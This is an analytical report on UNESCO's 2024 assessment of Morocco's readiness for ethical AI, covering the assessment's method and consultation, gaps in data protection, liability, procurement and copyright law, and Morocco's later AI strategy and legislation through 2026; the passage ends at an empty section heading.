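# UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment of Morocco: Findings, Recommendations and Follow-up

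## What the assessment was and how it was carried out

In 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published a study of how prepared Morocco was to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically. *Maroc Rapport d'évaluation de l'état de préparation à l'intelligence artificielle* covers Moroccan law, society, research, the economy and infrastructure, and ends with 17 recommendations. Morocco then had no AI law or national AI strategy, and UNESCO offered the study as groundwork for a strategy.

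Judging whether Morocco has since acted on the recommendations, or whether it did so because of them, requires some idea of how reliable the assessment was. That depends on how UNESCO and its Moroccan partners carried it out.

### The Recommendation and the readiness questionnaire

The study grew out of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation sets out values and principles, then the policy areas in which governments are to act, including ethical impact assessment, the governance of AI, gender, the environment, and communication and information. In her foreword to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), Gabriela Ramos, then the organisation's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, stated the underlying premise that self-regulation, until then the norm, is insufficient.

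States carry out the Recommendation voluntarily, as the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and they start from very different positions. In paragraph 49, UNESCO therefore undertook to develop a method for interested states to assess their readiness. This became the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which combines a questionnaire with consultation. UNESCO's staff wrote the first draft, and a group of more than 20 experts revised it, with a sub-group for each of its five dimensions. UNESCO launched the RAM in Prague on 13 December 2022.

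Each dimension mixes qualitative questions with quantitative indicators, for example:

| Dimension | A qualitative question | A quantitative indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does the country have rules for the public purchase of AI systems? | Score on the Open Data Inventory |
| Social and cultural | Is there a law or policy to reduce the digital gender gap? | Trust in AI or in technology |
| Scientific and educational | Do any courses teach both the technical and the ethical side of AI? | AI publications per capita |
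| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's impact on the labour market? | Share of job vacancies requiring AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? | Data centres per capita |

Many of the qualitative questions have follow-ups. On data protection, the national team first states whether the country has a law and then addresses eleven further points. These include whether people can have their data deleted, whether victims of a violation can get compensation, and whether anyone has assessed how well the law works. For the quantitative questions, the team can mostly use public datasets, and it may substitute local figures where a dataset omits the country. UNESCO accepts that some questions will go unanswered, as long as the team covers every category.

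The RAM produces a written report on where a country stands in each dimension, together with a roadmap. It has no weights or formula for combining the answers into an overall score, and UNESCO states that the aim is not to rank countries. UNESCO intends the assessment to be repeatable so that governments can track their progress, but with no overall score to compare, anyone measuring progress has to go through the recommendations individually.

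Ramos writes in the foreword to the Morocco report that the exercise led to an evaluation of the country's "rate of maturity", but the summary of key indicators contains no such rate. It consists of counts and other organisations' rankings, such as Morocco's 88th place among 193 countries in the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

### From announcement to publication

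Morocco committed to the Recommendation early, in March 2022, when the education minister, Chakib Benmoussa, announced in Rabat that the country was officially implementing it. UNESCO dates the announcement to 23 March, while The North Africa Post's *Ethics and AI* places it on a Thursday, which would make it the 24th. On 10 November 2022 Ghita Mezzour, the minister delegate in charge of digital transition and administrative reform, chaired the first meeting of a national steering committee on AI ethics.

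UNESCO's support project in Morocco dates from April 2023. It was part of a pilot that, according to UNESCO, covered Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for it. The lead national expert was Saida Belouali, a professor of AI ethics at Mohammed First University according to IndiaAI's *UNESCO's AI Ethics*. Belouali applied the RAM in Morocco, ran the consultation workshops and helped draft the diagnosis and the final report. The organisers sent the questionnaire to public and private sector representatives and used the replies as a starting point for discussion. Consultation meetings followed between July and October 2023.

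UNESCO published the report in French under the document code SHS/BIO/2024/AI-RAM/CR/1. Ramos and Mezzour presented it at a national conference in Rabat, on a Friday, according to The North Africa Post's *UNESCO presents Morocco's AI Readiness Assessment Report*. The summary of indicators is dated March 2024, which suggests the conference took place that month or later.

The last step of the RAM is to share the findings on UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a website meant to help governments exchange experiences. According to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), the site has country profiles, global statistics on matters such as AI incidents and private investment, and a "lab" to which outside experts contribute research and policy proposals.

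In the foreword to UNESCO's report, Ramos calls Morocco the first country in Africa and the Arab states to complete the diagnosis and its national report. This claim is only about completion, and it is consistent with Chile's report, UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), having come out earlier. At the Rabat conference, as The North Africa Post reported, Ramos went further and called Morocco the first African and Arab country to *implement* the Recommendation. That is much harder to defend, because implementation would mean laws and institutions, and the report Ramos was presenting is largely a list of the ones Morocco lacked. The looser wording was already two years old by then. Within days of the government's first announcement, Latrech (2022) wrote in *Morocco, UNESCO Pledge to Strengthen Artificial Intelligence Ethics* that Morocco "has implemented" the Recommendation.

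### Who took part in the consultation

UNESCO tabulates the meetings of 2023 as follows:

| Date | Meeting | Participants | Stakeholders represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | One workshop | 55 | 32 |
| 25 September | Steering committee | 19 | 10 |
| 17 and 18 October | Four workshops | 53 | 27 |
| 23 October | National colloquium: a plenary and four panels | 170 | 45 |

These figures add up to 297 attendances, but elsewhere UNESCO puts the total at more than 300 people. The difference may be due to a national forum that UNESCO lists among the activities but that is missing from the table. The larger problem is that people who attended more than one event, such as the July workshop and the October colloquium, are counted each time, so the number of different people consulted could be well under 300. The colloquium alone accounts for 57% of the attendances, and participants have less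 chance to speak at an event of that size than at a workshop.

UNESCO acknowledges that the consultation does not amount to a survey. The organisers assembled a mixed group and participation was voluntary, which introduces a bias that no correction can remove. UNESCO still judged the exercise solid enough to use, citing the rate of participation. However, the account of the consultation includes only the number of people who came and omits the number invited, which is needed to calculate that rate.

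Volunteer bias matters most where the report draws a policy conclusion from the meetings. According to UNESCO, a consensus emerged in favour of clear data governance with "flexible and innovative" regulation. UNESCO also records that participants, especially those from industry, constantly raised fears of rigid regulation, and that employers' organisations wanted faster AI adoption. A different group might have reached the same view, but the attendance table does not break participants down by sector, so readers cannot tell how far the consensus reflects Moroccan opinion rather than who attended.

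The consultation largely left out the general public. In its acknowledgements, UNESCO describes the Moroccan participants as professionals from government, universities, business and civil society. In Chile, it consulted more than 300 people, including members of the public as well as experts and representatives of civil society. The choice in Morocco is understandable, since UNESCO observed that debate about AI there hardly reached beyond informed people in universities and industry. But neither the consultation nor the rest of the report can show what other Moroccans think of AI. UNESCO found no measure of their trust in AI and used their use of online public services instead. This is at best a distant proxy, because people may well renew a document online to save a trip, whatever they think of automated decisions.

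### The ministry's role and the quality of the evidence

The Ministry of Digital Transition and Administration Reform was both a subject of the assessment and a partner in it. Its minister chaired the steering committee, and its staff helped to organise the workshops and collect the information, while the assessment examined its online services and training schemes. Some of this overlap is part of the RAM's design. A consultant or research body, described as independent, conducts the assessment, and the ministry responsible for AI or digital policy supplies a member of the national team that supports it. In Morocco the lead expert, Belouali, also came from within the field she was assessing. This kind of overlap is hard to avoid in a country with a small community of AI ethicists. The report lists an AI week that her university held in 2022 among its examples of promising national initiatives.

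UNESCO defends the ministry's involvement on the grounds that it gave Morocco ownership of the result. It also says that working together allowed the partners to gather as much information as possible and to reflect national circumstances. The UNESCO methodology adds a more practical argument, that a team without political backing may struggle to get access to government agencies or hard-to-obtain data.

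This argument works well for facts, such as whether Morocco has a given law, because anyone can check them. It is weaker for judgements, such as whether a programme works or whether the country has a "favourable" environment for AI, because the ministry has a stake in the answer. Still, the report includes unflattering results despite the partnership. UNESCO notes that Morocco came 128th of 193 countries for online participation in 2022, and that its score for online public services was low compared with Tunisia's. Both figures come from a United Nations survey. The heavy use of outside indices therefore offers some protection against bias from a ministry judging its own work.

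UNESCO acknowledges that its picture of the country depends on whatever data was available, and some of that data was old. The March 2024 summary combines a cybersecurity ranking from 2020 with open-data and e-government rankings from 2022. It can also be hard to tell from a ranking whether a policy achieves anything. The RAM's follow-up questions are meant to address this, but the report's answers are uneven. For instance, it mentions a 2019 evaluation of the national education strategy, but its pages on the 2009 data protection law, Law 09-08, describe the rights the law grants without any evidence of how well it protects them.

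The report also contains plain errors. In the summary, UNESCO says the number of Moroccan AI research publications grew from 89 in 2012 to 1,123 in 2022, but in the research chapter it gives 89 as the total for 2012 to 2017. Both passages cite the OECD's AI database. Annual output grew almost thirteenfold in a decade if the first version is right, or roughly 76-fold from an average of about 15 publications a year from 2012 to 2017 if the second is. Neither passage gives publications per capita, which is the figure the RAM calls for.

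The summary of key indicators mislabels a figure for internet use. It lists 30.3 million internet subscribers in 2022 and 38.3 million at the end of 2023, an apparent gain of eight million in about a year. In the body of the report, the 30.3 million are people who use the internet, and only the 38.3 million are subscriptions. One person can hold several subscriptions, so the apparent gain comes from comparing two different measures.

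## Gaps in the law: data protection, liability, public purchasing and copyright

Morocco had no AI law when UNESCO assessed it, but it had laws in all four areas of "cyberlaw" that the United Nations trade body, UNCTAD, tracks: electronic transactions, consumer protection, data protection and cybercrime. UNESCO placed Morocco ahead of Tunisia, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and India on this measure, and concluded that the existing laws could provide a legislative base for AI.

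The count only weakly supports that conclusion. UNESCO uses it to record only whether a country has a law in each category, so Law 09-08 counts as much as a law written with machine learning in mind. The four categories also leave out liability for harm, public purchasing and copyright. UNESCO was aware of most of this. In her foreword, Ramos mentions the four laws and then immediately says that the rules on personal data need updating and that there is no liability regime for AI and no provisions for buying it.

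UNESCO addresses these gaps in recommendations 1 to 4, which concern regulation, and in a short passage of recommendation 16. Some of these recommendations are very general. Recommendation 3, for instance, is to continuously monitor the ethical effects of AI and educate the public about them. UNESCO does not assign this work to a particular body, though it notes that Morocco already has watchdogs and a standards agency.

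### Personal data and what AI can infer from it

Law 09-08 can apply to any use of AI that involves personal data. UNESCO explains that when an organisation collects data about someone, that person has a right to know who is responsible for the processing, what the data is for and who will receive it. The person can also have the data corrected or object to its use. Under article 4, an organisation may process personal data only if the person has clearly consented to the planned operation or set of operations.

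The law exempts purely personal or household use, and data collected and processed in the interest of national defence or state security. UNESCO lists surveillance by facial recognition among the threats to civil rights, but a security agency's use of it could fall outside the law. None of the 17 recommendations proposes narrowing the security exemption.

UNESCO's main concern is inferred data, information about a person that a system derives from other data, including data that was not originally personal. Suppose a supermarket removes customers' names from its till records and sells the records to a lender. The lender uses them to train a model, which learns which everyday goods people tend to buy alongside glucose test strips. A woman then applies for a loan and shares her grocery receipts to prove her household spending. She has never bought test strips, but her shopping fits the pattern,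 so the model marks her as a likely diabetic and the lender turns her down.

The loan applicant's rights under Law 09-08 are now hard to use. She consented to a check on her spending, but whether that consent covers an inference about her health depends on how broadly "set of operations" is read. She cannot correct an entry she does not know exists. If she asks for reasons, the lender may be unable to explain the output of an opaque model, a problem UNESCO also raises. The anonymous till records were arguably never personal data, in which case the law did not apply to the step that made the inference possible.

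Recommendation 1 is to adapt legal norms to new phenomena such as this one, but UNESCO does not say how the law should treat an inference, for example whether it counts as personal data or needs separate consent. It proposes pilot projects with data trusts, in which several parties share data securely under a trustee's control. UNESCO took the idea from writing on Quebec's trust law and from a 2017 review of the AI industry for the British government. A trustee could refuse to give the lender the supermarket's records, or allow their use only for detecting fraud. This would help with data inside the trust, but not with the receipts that the applicant hands over herself.

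The rest of recommendation 1 is about consumer protection. UNESCO argues that some online platforms put growth ahead of their users' safety, and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the video-call company Zoom as an example. It proposes certification to prevent and reduce risks, and rules that require platforms to be open about their prices and how they handle personal data.

Morocco has started to revise Law 09-08. The Moroccan news site Hespress, relying on an unnamed source, reported this on 22 November 2026 in *المغرب يستعد لضبط معالجة المعطيات الشخصية بالتقنيات الحديثة* (2026). According to El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era*, the proposed amendments had reached the General Secretariat of the Government, which reviews draft laws. The Ministry of Justice and the CNDP, the national data protection commission, drafted them to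 adapt the law to AI, blockchain and precision medicine. Parliament has not adopted the amendments, and no final timetable is public. The full text is also unpublished, so it is impossible to tell whether they deal with inferred data.

The revision also has causes that predate UNESCO's report. In 2019 Morocco joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on the automated processing of personal data, and UNESCO thought this made a change to the law inevitable. The New Development Model, a national plan from 2021, called for faster legislation on personal data.

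### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

If the lender's guess is wrong and the applicant loses the house she was buying because of the refusal, she has to rely on general civil law for compensation. Morocco's code of obligations and contracts requires anyone who harms another person through a wrongful act to repair the damage. UNESCO describes three grounds for a claim: fault, liability for things in someone's charge, and liability for defective products. To claim for fault, she would have to prove that someone acted wrongly, that she suffered a loss, and that the wrongful act caused it.

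Her loss is easier to prove than fault. To show fault, she needs to know how the model reached its result, and the companies she is suing hold the evidence. Even with full access, an expert may be unable to say why the model flagged her. The lender, the model's developer and the supermarket are all possible defendants, and each can blame the others. A product liability claim would spare her from proving fault, but she would have to show that the model was defective, and a model can be wrong about one person while working as its developer intended.

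UNESCO expects victims to have major difficulties for the same two reasons, the complexity of AI systems and the number of actors. It also cites a warning from the International Telecommunication Union that developing countries may lack people with the skills to detect and understand harm caused by AI. Better access to evidence would do little for the applicant if she could not find an expert to interpret it.

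In recommendation 4, UNESCO suggests that Morocco consider creating a liability regime specific to AI and updating the code. It does not say how the new regime and the updated code should fit together. F. El Idrissi, whose 2023 article on AI and civil liability UNESCO quotes, favoured modernising the code while keeping the basic principles of liability for wrongful acts.

UNESCO offered Moroccan legislators the European Commission's proposals as a starting point. These would give claimants easier access to evidence and create a presumption of causality. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, a court could presume the causal link, and the defendant would have to disprove it.

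Part of that starting point is no longer available. In February 2025, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Union did adopt the companion proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and has its own rules on evidence and presumptions for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Moroccan legislators can still borrow from it for defective products, but it is less useful for fault-based claims, such as one against a lender that misuses a sound model.

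In July 2026 Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, then the digital minister, called for a new model of accountability for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Her call is consistent with the aim of recommendation 4, but it does not settle who must compensate whom or what the injured person must prove.

### Public purchasing

Governments can influence AI through what they buy, because suppliers must accept their conditions to win a contract. UNESCO puts public contracts at 15 to 17% of Morocco's GDP, citing a 2019 guide by the country's anti-corruption body and the OECD. This covers all purchases, and UNESCO gives no separate figure for AI.

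Morocco had no rules specific to buying AI. UNESCO thought that general procurement law could apply and cited a decree of 20 March 2013, but decree 2-22-431 had already replaced it in September 2023. The general rules that UNESCO describes target corruption, conflicts of interest and unfair competition. They may help a ministry choose a chatbot supplier honestly, but the ministry could still end up with a system that works badly in Moroccan Arabic or that no outsider is allowed to audit.

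None of the 17 recommendations addresses public purchasing, even though Ramos names the gap in her foreword and the RAM includes a question about it. The closest is a proposal from the consultations to make the public administration an exemplary user of AI, with a framework for responsible use. The omission is odd because purchasing conditions would have been one of the easier ways to obtain the audits UNESCO wants under recommendation 2.

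Procurement came up again on 10 November 2026, when Ahmed Rahhou, the minister for AI, digital transition and administrative reform, presented his budget to a committee of the House of Representatives. According to Hespress' *المغرب يتجه نحو تقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي.. رحو يحذر من مخاطر المنع* (2026), Rahhou wanted to give private companies and startups access to public contracts and to set a clear framework for startups' participation. These proposals concern who may sell AI to the state, which is a separate matter from standards for the systems themselves. The need for such standards would grow if many new suppliers came in.

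### Copyright

AI raises two main copyright questions: whether anyone owns what a system generates, and whether developers may train systems on protected works without permission. UNESCO cites a Beijing Internet Court decision of 27 November 2023 that granted copyright protection to a work generated with AI. It says that in the rest of the world only a natural person can hold such a right. This overstates the difference, because the Beijing court treated the person who had prompted the system as the author.

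On AI training, UNESCO points to artists who use Glaze, a University of Chicago program that adds markings to a work to disrupt AI systems that try to use it. UNESCO takes this as a sign that regulation is urgent, but offers little advice. In recommendation 16, which is mostly about heritage and the environment, it asks Morocco to pay particular attention to the status of AI-generated works and to literary and artistic property, but does not take a position on either question.

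Morocco reformed its copyright law two years later. According to Al Mazouzi (2026), in *Morocco Adopts New Copyright, Journalism Laws to Meet Digital Challenges*, the House of Representatives passed the bill by 85 votes to 35 on 6 July 2026. The upper house passed it a week later. The government said the reform was meant to keep up with rapid technological and digital change in the use of literary and artistic works, according to اليوم 24's *مجلس الحكومة يصادق على مشروع قانون يتعلق بحقوق المؤلف والحقوق المجاورة*.

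That purpose could easily have included AI, but allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026), a reprint from the Casablanca newspaper Libération, describes the new Law 013-26 as a piracy law and does not mention AI. The law has been in force since 10 August. It allows sworn inspectors from the copyright office to enter premises and copy records, and sets penalties for repeat offenders of up to four years in prison and a fine of 600,000 dirhams. It also requires telecoms operators to block illegal broadcasts, generally on a court order.

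The law might still affect AI, because it extends the concept of piracy to any unauthorised exploitation of a work through digital techniques or on the internet. A publisher could argue that this covers copying novels into a training set, a developer would presumably answer that parliament meant to target pirated television, and Moroccan courts may have to decide. As allAfrica describes it, the reform does not settle who owns the output of an AI system.

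### The dispute over how strictly to regulate

Industry's fear of rigid rules was prominent in the 2023 consultation, but there were also concerns that organisations would collect personal information abusively and harm fundamental freedoms by doing so. Several participants wanted a way to trace how developers had put their datasets together, so that it would be clear who was responsible for them.

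UNESCO tried to accommodate both sides. It described its regulatory, institutional and training measures as a "condition suspensive", a legal term for a condition that must be met before an obligation takes effect. Taken literally, this means Morocco should have safeguards in place before it expands its use of AI. But UNESCO also wrote that regulation should not mean constraints and slower innovation. Recommendation 2 therefore supplements legislation with more flexible instruments, including audits, regulatory sandboxes and certification against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems.

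In a sandbox, a firm tests a product under real conditions while the regulator temporarily suspends certain rules. The idea comes from financial technology in Britain, and UNESCO names Denmark, Sweden, Portugal and Norway as examples. Sandboxes let a regulator learn about a product before writing permanent rules for it. They suit Morocco less well because it has no AI rules to suspend. It could only relax existing law, possibly including Law 09-08, and people worried about privacy would have good reason to object.

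The same disagreement was still visible in 2026. In June, Omar Seghrouchni of the CNDP argued that AI could not succeed without data protection (Yao, 2026, *Omar Seghrouchni (CNDP) : «Pas de succès pour l’IA sans protection des données»*). In July, the minister Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni said that a bill on digital resilience was struggling because it "disturbs many people", and promised to keep fighting for it. Le 360's *Souveraineté numérique* identifies this bill as the planned "X.0" law and says it is based on security and privacy by design. It is unclear whether the government that took over later in the year has kept the bill.

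In November Rahhou told the House committee that work on a legal framework for AI had begun. He said banning AI tools would be the most dangerous option because people would keep using them without guidance. A week later, in Hespress' *المغرب يخطط لتقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي دون التزامات على الشركات العالمية* (2026), he said the coming law, still under discussion, would regulate how people use AI. It would forbid some uses, require a licence, a declaration or tracking for others, and leave the rest free. It would also make it illegal to exploit a person's voice or image without consent, and would require consent above all for personal data.

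The law would impose no obligations on global AI companies, on the grounds that they only provide a service. Rahhou said that other countries with AI laws, including those in the European Union, had also moved towards regulating use. This is only partly true of the European Union, whose AI Act bans certain uses but also places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and models, including foreign ones.

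A law of this kind could help the loan applicant, because it might let the authorities punish the lender for inferring her illness without consent. But it would not require a foreign developer to explain the model or submit to an audit, so she might still lack the evidence to win compensation. The plan is also hard to reconcile with UNESCO's advice, because platform transparency and checks throughout a system's life cycle both place duties on the supplier. Rahhou's approach does have a practical advantage, since Morocco can enforce rules against a local bank far more easily than against a company in California. The state could still impose some of these duties by contract if it refused to buy systems without audit rights.

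Little evidence suggests that UNESCO's report shaped any of these texts. Rahhou named laws in Asia, Europe and Latin America as precedents. El Khyat, Le 360 and allAfrica do not mention the report in their accounts of the data protection amendments, the resilience bill and the copyright law. The amendments themselves could cite it, but readers cannot check this until the government publishes them.

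## Gaps in strategy, institutions and data

Morocco had no national AI strategy when UNESCO assessed it. The government had issued a series of digital strategies since 2005 and set up an agency for digital development in 2017, but none of these dealt mainly with AI. The only official body for AI policy that UNESCO names is the ethics steering committee, whose task was to carry out the Recommendation.

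UNESCO is not entirely consistent about this gap. Its chapter on government policy describes the measures Morocco had put in place as "equivalent" to an AI strategy because they covered many aspects of digital transformation. This overstates what they covered. Broadband and online services make AI easier to adopt, but a policy on them does not settle which uses of AI the state will pay for, or who decides when ministries disagree.

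### Morocco's place in the readiness index

UNESCO compared Morocco with other countries using Oxford Insights' 2023 index, in which Morocco ranked 88th with a score of 43.34 out of 100. Egypt ranked 62nd (52.69), Tunisia 81st (46.07) and Algeria 120th (35.99).

*Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) combines 39 indicators to estimate how ready a government is to use AI in public services. The indicators fall into three groups: the government itself, the technology sector that supplies it, and data and infrastructure. The ranking therefore reflects preconditions rather than results. It is also weak evidence that Morocco needed a strategy, because strategic vision is part of the score.

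Hankins and colleagues noticed that some countries working with UNESCO might produce ethical guidelines before they had an overall AI strategy, although the strategy usually comes first. Morocco was in this position, as it had committed to ethical principles for AI but had not decided what it wanted to use AI for.

In the 2025 edition, which Oxford Insights corrected in January 2026, Morocco is 86th of 195. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the question to how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They also raised the number of indicators to 69 and arranged them under six headings, on which three North African countries score as follows:

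| Heading | Morocco (86th) | Tunisia (88th) | Egypt (52nd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 23.00 | 19.50 | 100.00 |
| Governance | 78.75 | 59.00 | 67.50 |
| AI infrastructure | 48.12 | 43.61 | 47.71 |
| Public sector adoption | 34.90 | 51.19 | 60.07 |
| Development and diffusion | 30.81 | 36.68 | 47.68 |
| Resilience | 39.78 | 36.76 | 61.14 |

Morocco scores slightly higher than Egypt on infrastructure, so infrastructure does not explain why it ranks 34 places lower. The widest gap is in policy capacity, which depends on a clear national vision for AI and the resources to support it. Egypt had just replaced its first AI strategy with a new one.

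The governance score is more surprising because it puts Morocco just above Singapore (78.30). Iida and colleagues look for clear principles and practices that support them, and they accept soft law in place of legislation. A country can therefore score well without an AI law or a liability regime.

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, then the digital minister, told a meeting in Kuwait that Morocco had climbed 14 places and credited national policy, according to Assahifa's *Morocco Climbs 14 Spots in 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, Minister Says*. Since the climb took Morocco to the mid-80s, the country must have ranked about 100th the year before. Most of the climb recovered places lost since 2023, and the index's new method makes it hard to tell how much was due to policy.

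### Data, computing and connections

UNESCO was more positive about Morocco's data. The non-profit organisation Open Data Watch ranked the country 35th of 195 for open data in 2022. Morocco had run a national open data portal since 2011. Government agencies exchange records through a platform called GISRE, which had 62 partners and handled 396,642 transactions a day.

The World Bank's scores for Morocco's statistical system are more mixed. It gave Morocco 86 for data products, such as published social and economic statistics, 60 for data sources, such as censuses and surveys, and 45 for data infrastructure. Data infrastructure here refers mainly to foundations such as statistical methods and standards, rather than servers.

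Both ratings mainly cover official statistics, which are a small part of what AI developers need. A table of the national wheat harvest by year helps a country's score, but a company that wants to predict harvests needs records for individual fields, matched with soil and rainfall, in a format a program can read. This may be why, despite the good ranking, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which advises the government and parliament, calls the release of public data sluggish in *Quels usages et quelles perspectives de développement de l’intelligence artificielle au Maroc ?* (2024).

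Computing capacity is harder to judge. In its summary, UNESCO counts one supercomputer and five data centres, but its detailed list shows that the supercomputer is in one of the five, the African Supercomputing Center at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Benguérir. Companies own the other four, three of which are in Casablanca. UNESCO calls the supercomputer the most powerful in Africa, but the list gives only each site's owner and location, so readers cannot tell whether anyone could train a large AI model there or whether a Moroccan startup could afford to.

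Internet subscriptions in Morocco amounted to 103.42% of the population at the end of 2023, but only 87.4% of households had a connection in 2022. The subscription rate can exceed 100% even when some households have no connection, because one person can hold several subscriptions.

The household figure is more useful for AI because people who are offline leave few digital records for a system to learn from. In rural areas, 77.3% of households had an internet connection, compared with 91.6% in towns. The gap was much larger for computers and tablets, at 48.1% compared with 82.7%. Data that developers gather online will therefore tend to over-represent people in towns.

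### What UNESCO recommended

In recommendation 5, UNESCO advised Morocco to link AI to Digital Morocco 2030, the national digital strategy then in preparation. Officials were to identify which of the strategy's initiatives could use AI, and the new commission overseeing the strategy was to take charge of AI as well. This would have avoided creating another institution. However, UNESCO does not explain how the commission would share the work with the ethics steering committee. A commission whose main job is to deliver a digital strategy may also come to see ethical review as a delay.

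Recommendations 6 and 7 are about data. Suppose, for example, that the agriculture ministry wants a telephone assistant that tells farmers when to irrigate. The weather, soil and groundwater records may be in different agencies and formats. GISRE can pass a record between agencies, but a developer needs years of records that someone has already collected, cleaned and labelled. In recommendation 6, UNESCO proposes stores of such data, a framework for sharing data, common standards and more capacity in national data centres. If the records identify individual farmers, pooling them also raises the privacy problems of Law 09-08.

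The assistant must also handle the languages its callers speak. Many will speak Darija, the Moroccan form of Arabic, or an Amazigh (Berber) language, and a system trained mainly on French and standard Arabic may misinterpret their questions. In recommendation 7, UNESCO calls for good data that represents local conditions and for research on language technology for local languages. It also warns that people may regard an unregulated AI system as more impartial than a human, for instance in recruitment or bank lending. If the system's data left out part of the population, that trust would make its mistakes harder to challenge.

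Recommendation 8, on international cooperation, is the vaguest of the four. UNESCO argues that shared rules make trade easier and prevent "legislative havens", countries that attract AI companies by regulating them lightly. It then describes its own global forum, network of experts and platform for women in AI ethics, but gives Morocco no specific task.

A matrix at the end of the report lists all 17 recommendations next to the policy areas of the Recommendation. It has no deadlines, budgets or indicators, and no column for the body responsible. The text names a responsible body in a few cases, such as the commission in recommendation 5, but not for the data stores. The digital ministry, the statistics office and the digital development agency could each reasonably wait for one of the others to start. Without indicators, the government could also claim success too easily, for example by saying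 it had carried out recommendation 7 after paying for a single language project.

### From Digital Morocco 2030 to a ministry for AI

The government launched Digital Morocco 2030 in September 2024, with a budget of 11 billion dirhams for 2024 to 2026. This covers the whole programme, from online public services to support for startups, so it does not show how much of it goes to AI.

CESE had adopted its opinion on AI three months earlier, on 27 June 2024. It found that Morocco lacked a clear and coherent national vision for AI, and called for a strategy that would create the conditions for a national AI industry by 2030. While UNESCO's recommendations extend to health, education, culture, agriculture and energy, CESE advised Morocco to develop AI for two or three sectors at most, to avoid spreading its resources too thinly, and suggested education, health and agriculture. This is sensible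 given the country's shortage of AI specialists. CESE also proposed a public-private investment fund and tax incentives for companies that develop AI or use it to raise productivity. These proposals give the government more to act on than a general call to find synergies.

The digital ministry held a national conference on AI in July 2025. In January 2026 it presented a roadmap, Maroc IA 2030, at an event called AI Made in Morocco. MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Rises 14 Spots in AI Readiness Index, Launches National AI Institutes* (2026) reports that Seghrouchni presented AI there as a pillar of technological sovereignty and of fairness between regions. The roadmap partly fills the gap UNESCO found. It came too late for the 2025 readiness index, so Morocco's low score for policy capacity does not reflect it.

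The ministry's name then changed to include AI. In June 2026, *Morocco Outlines Digital Sovereignty Vision at UN Open Source Week* (Moho Amer, 2026) still described Seghrouchni as minister of digital transition and administration reform. By November, after the change of government, Ahmed Rahhou was minister for AI, digital transition and administrative reform. This resembles recommendation 5 because one institution is now responsible for both AI and the digital strategy. But UNESCO had proposed a commission, and a single ministry may find it harder than a commission would to persuade other ministries to release their data.

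The 2027 finance bill also discusses AI at length, according to a commentary by Mehdi Ouassat in Libération, which allAfrica republished in October 2026. The bill warns that a few international companies control semiconductors, cloud services and the main AI models. It proposes developing national capacity, diversifying suppliers and reducing the risks of depending on foreign ones. Ouassat, who writes from the viewpoint of the socialist USFP party, covers the bill's diagnosis and aims but not its budget lines, so his commentary is better evidence of the government's priorities than of its spending.

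UNESCO's report may have strengthened the case for an AI strategy, but it probably did not prompt all these developments, since others in Morocco were making that case before the assessment began. The OECD's database of AI policies lists a Moroccan AI strategy and roadmap with a start year of 2021. In the same year, CESE recommended making AI a national priority, and UNESCO quotes this advice in support of recommendation 5. CESE presented its 2024 opinion as a continuation of its own earlier work. The opinion's summary mentions UNESCO only in listing Morocco's adoption of the organisation's recommendations on AI among the country's international commitments. Concern about sovereignty also came from within Morocco, since participants in the 2023 consultation had already raised the control of data, software and cloud services.

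### Language and computing projects

Later proposals are closest to UNESCO's advice in the area of language technology. CESE recommended a "sovereign" language model based on data in Darija, so that people could use digital services whatever their level of education. This would help people who speak Darija but read little French or standard Arabic. But the proposal names only Darija and would not help people who mainly speak an Amazigh language, although Amazigh has been an official language since 2011.

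A broader agreement, described in Middle East AI News' *Morocco to develop responsible national AI platform*, aims to support national platforms for generative AI, built on Moroccan models that learn from the country's language, culture and legal framework. The newsletter mentions UNESCO's Recommendation as an international blueprint for such efforts, but it does not show that the Morocco report led to the agreement. How well the platforms serve Moroccans will depend partly on which dialects the developers record and whether they test the models with rural speakers.

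The OECD lists a planned technology hub called Eureka Park, which would include an AI data centre, data services for training AI systems and a startup incubator. The entry gives 2024 as the start year, but that does not prove that the data centre has opened.

GISRE and the supercomputer are in operation, but both existed before UNESCO published its report. Digital Morocco 2030 has a budget, but it does not show how much goes to AI. The language platforms and Eureka Park are so far only commitments, so neither yet adds to the data and computing base that UNESCO described.

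### Morocco's international role

Morocco was already active internationally when UNESCO recommended more cooperation. CESE notes that by June 2024 the country had co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI for sustainable development. Mohammed VI Polytechnic University founded AI Movement, a centre with an African mission, in 2020. The centre's work includes applied research and training, and in November 2023 it became the first AI centre in Africa under UNESCO's auspices.

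In June 2026 Morocco co-organised UN Open Source Week in New York, where governments and technology experts discussed the role of open-source software in AI and public digital services. According to Moho Amer, Seghrouchni argued there that access to new technologies is no longer enough and countries must also be able to understand and develop them and decide how to use them. She described a "third digital way", in which Morocco works with global technology companies but keeps control of what matters most to it.

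Open-source AI suits this policy well. Moroccan developers can take a model that someone else has paid to train, adapt it to Darija and run it on servers in Morocco, so sensitive data stays in the country. They would still need imported chips, and the supplier of the original model could stop releasing new versions.

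## Gaps in skills, research and social policy

UNESCO found that Morocco educated many engineers but spent little on research and lost some of its young specialists to other countries. It also found that Morocco's policies on equality, culture and the environment did not yet deal with AI.

### Research and teaching

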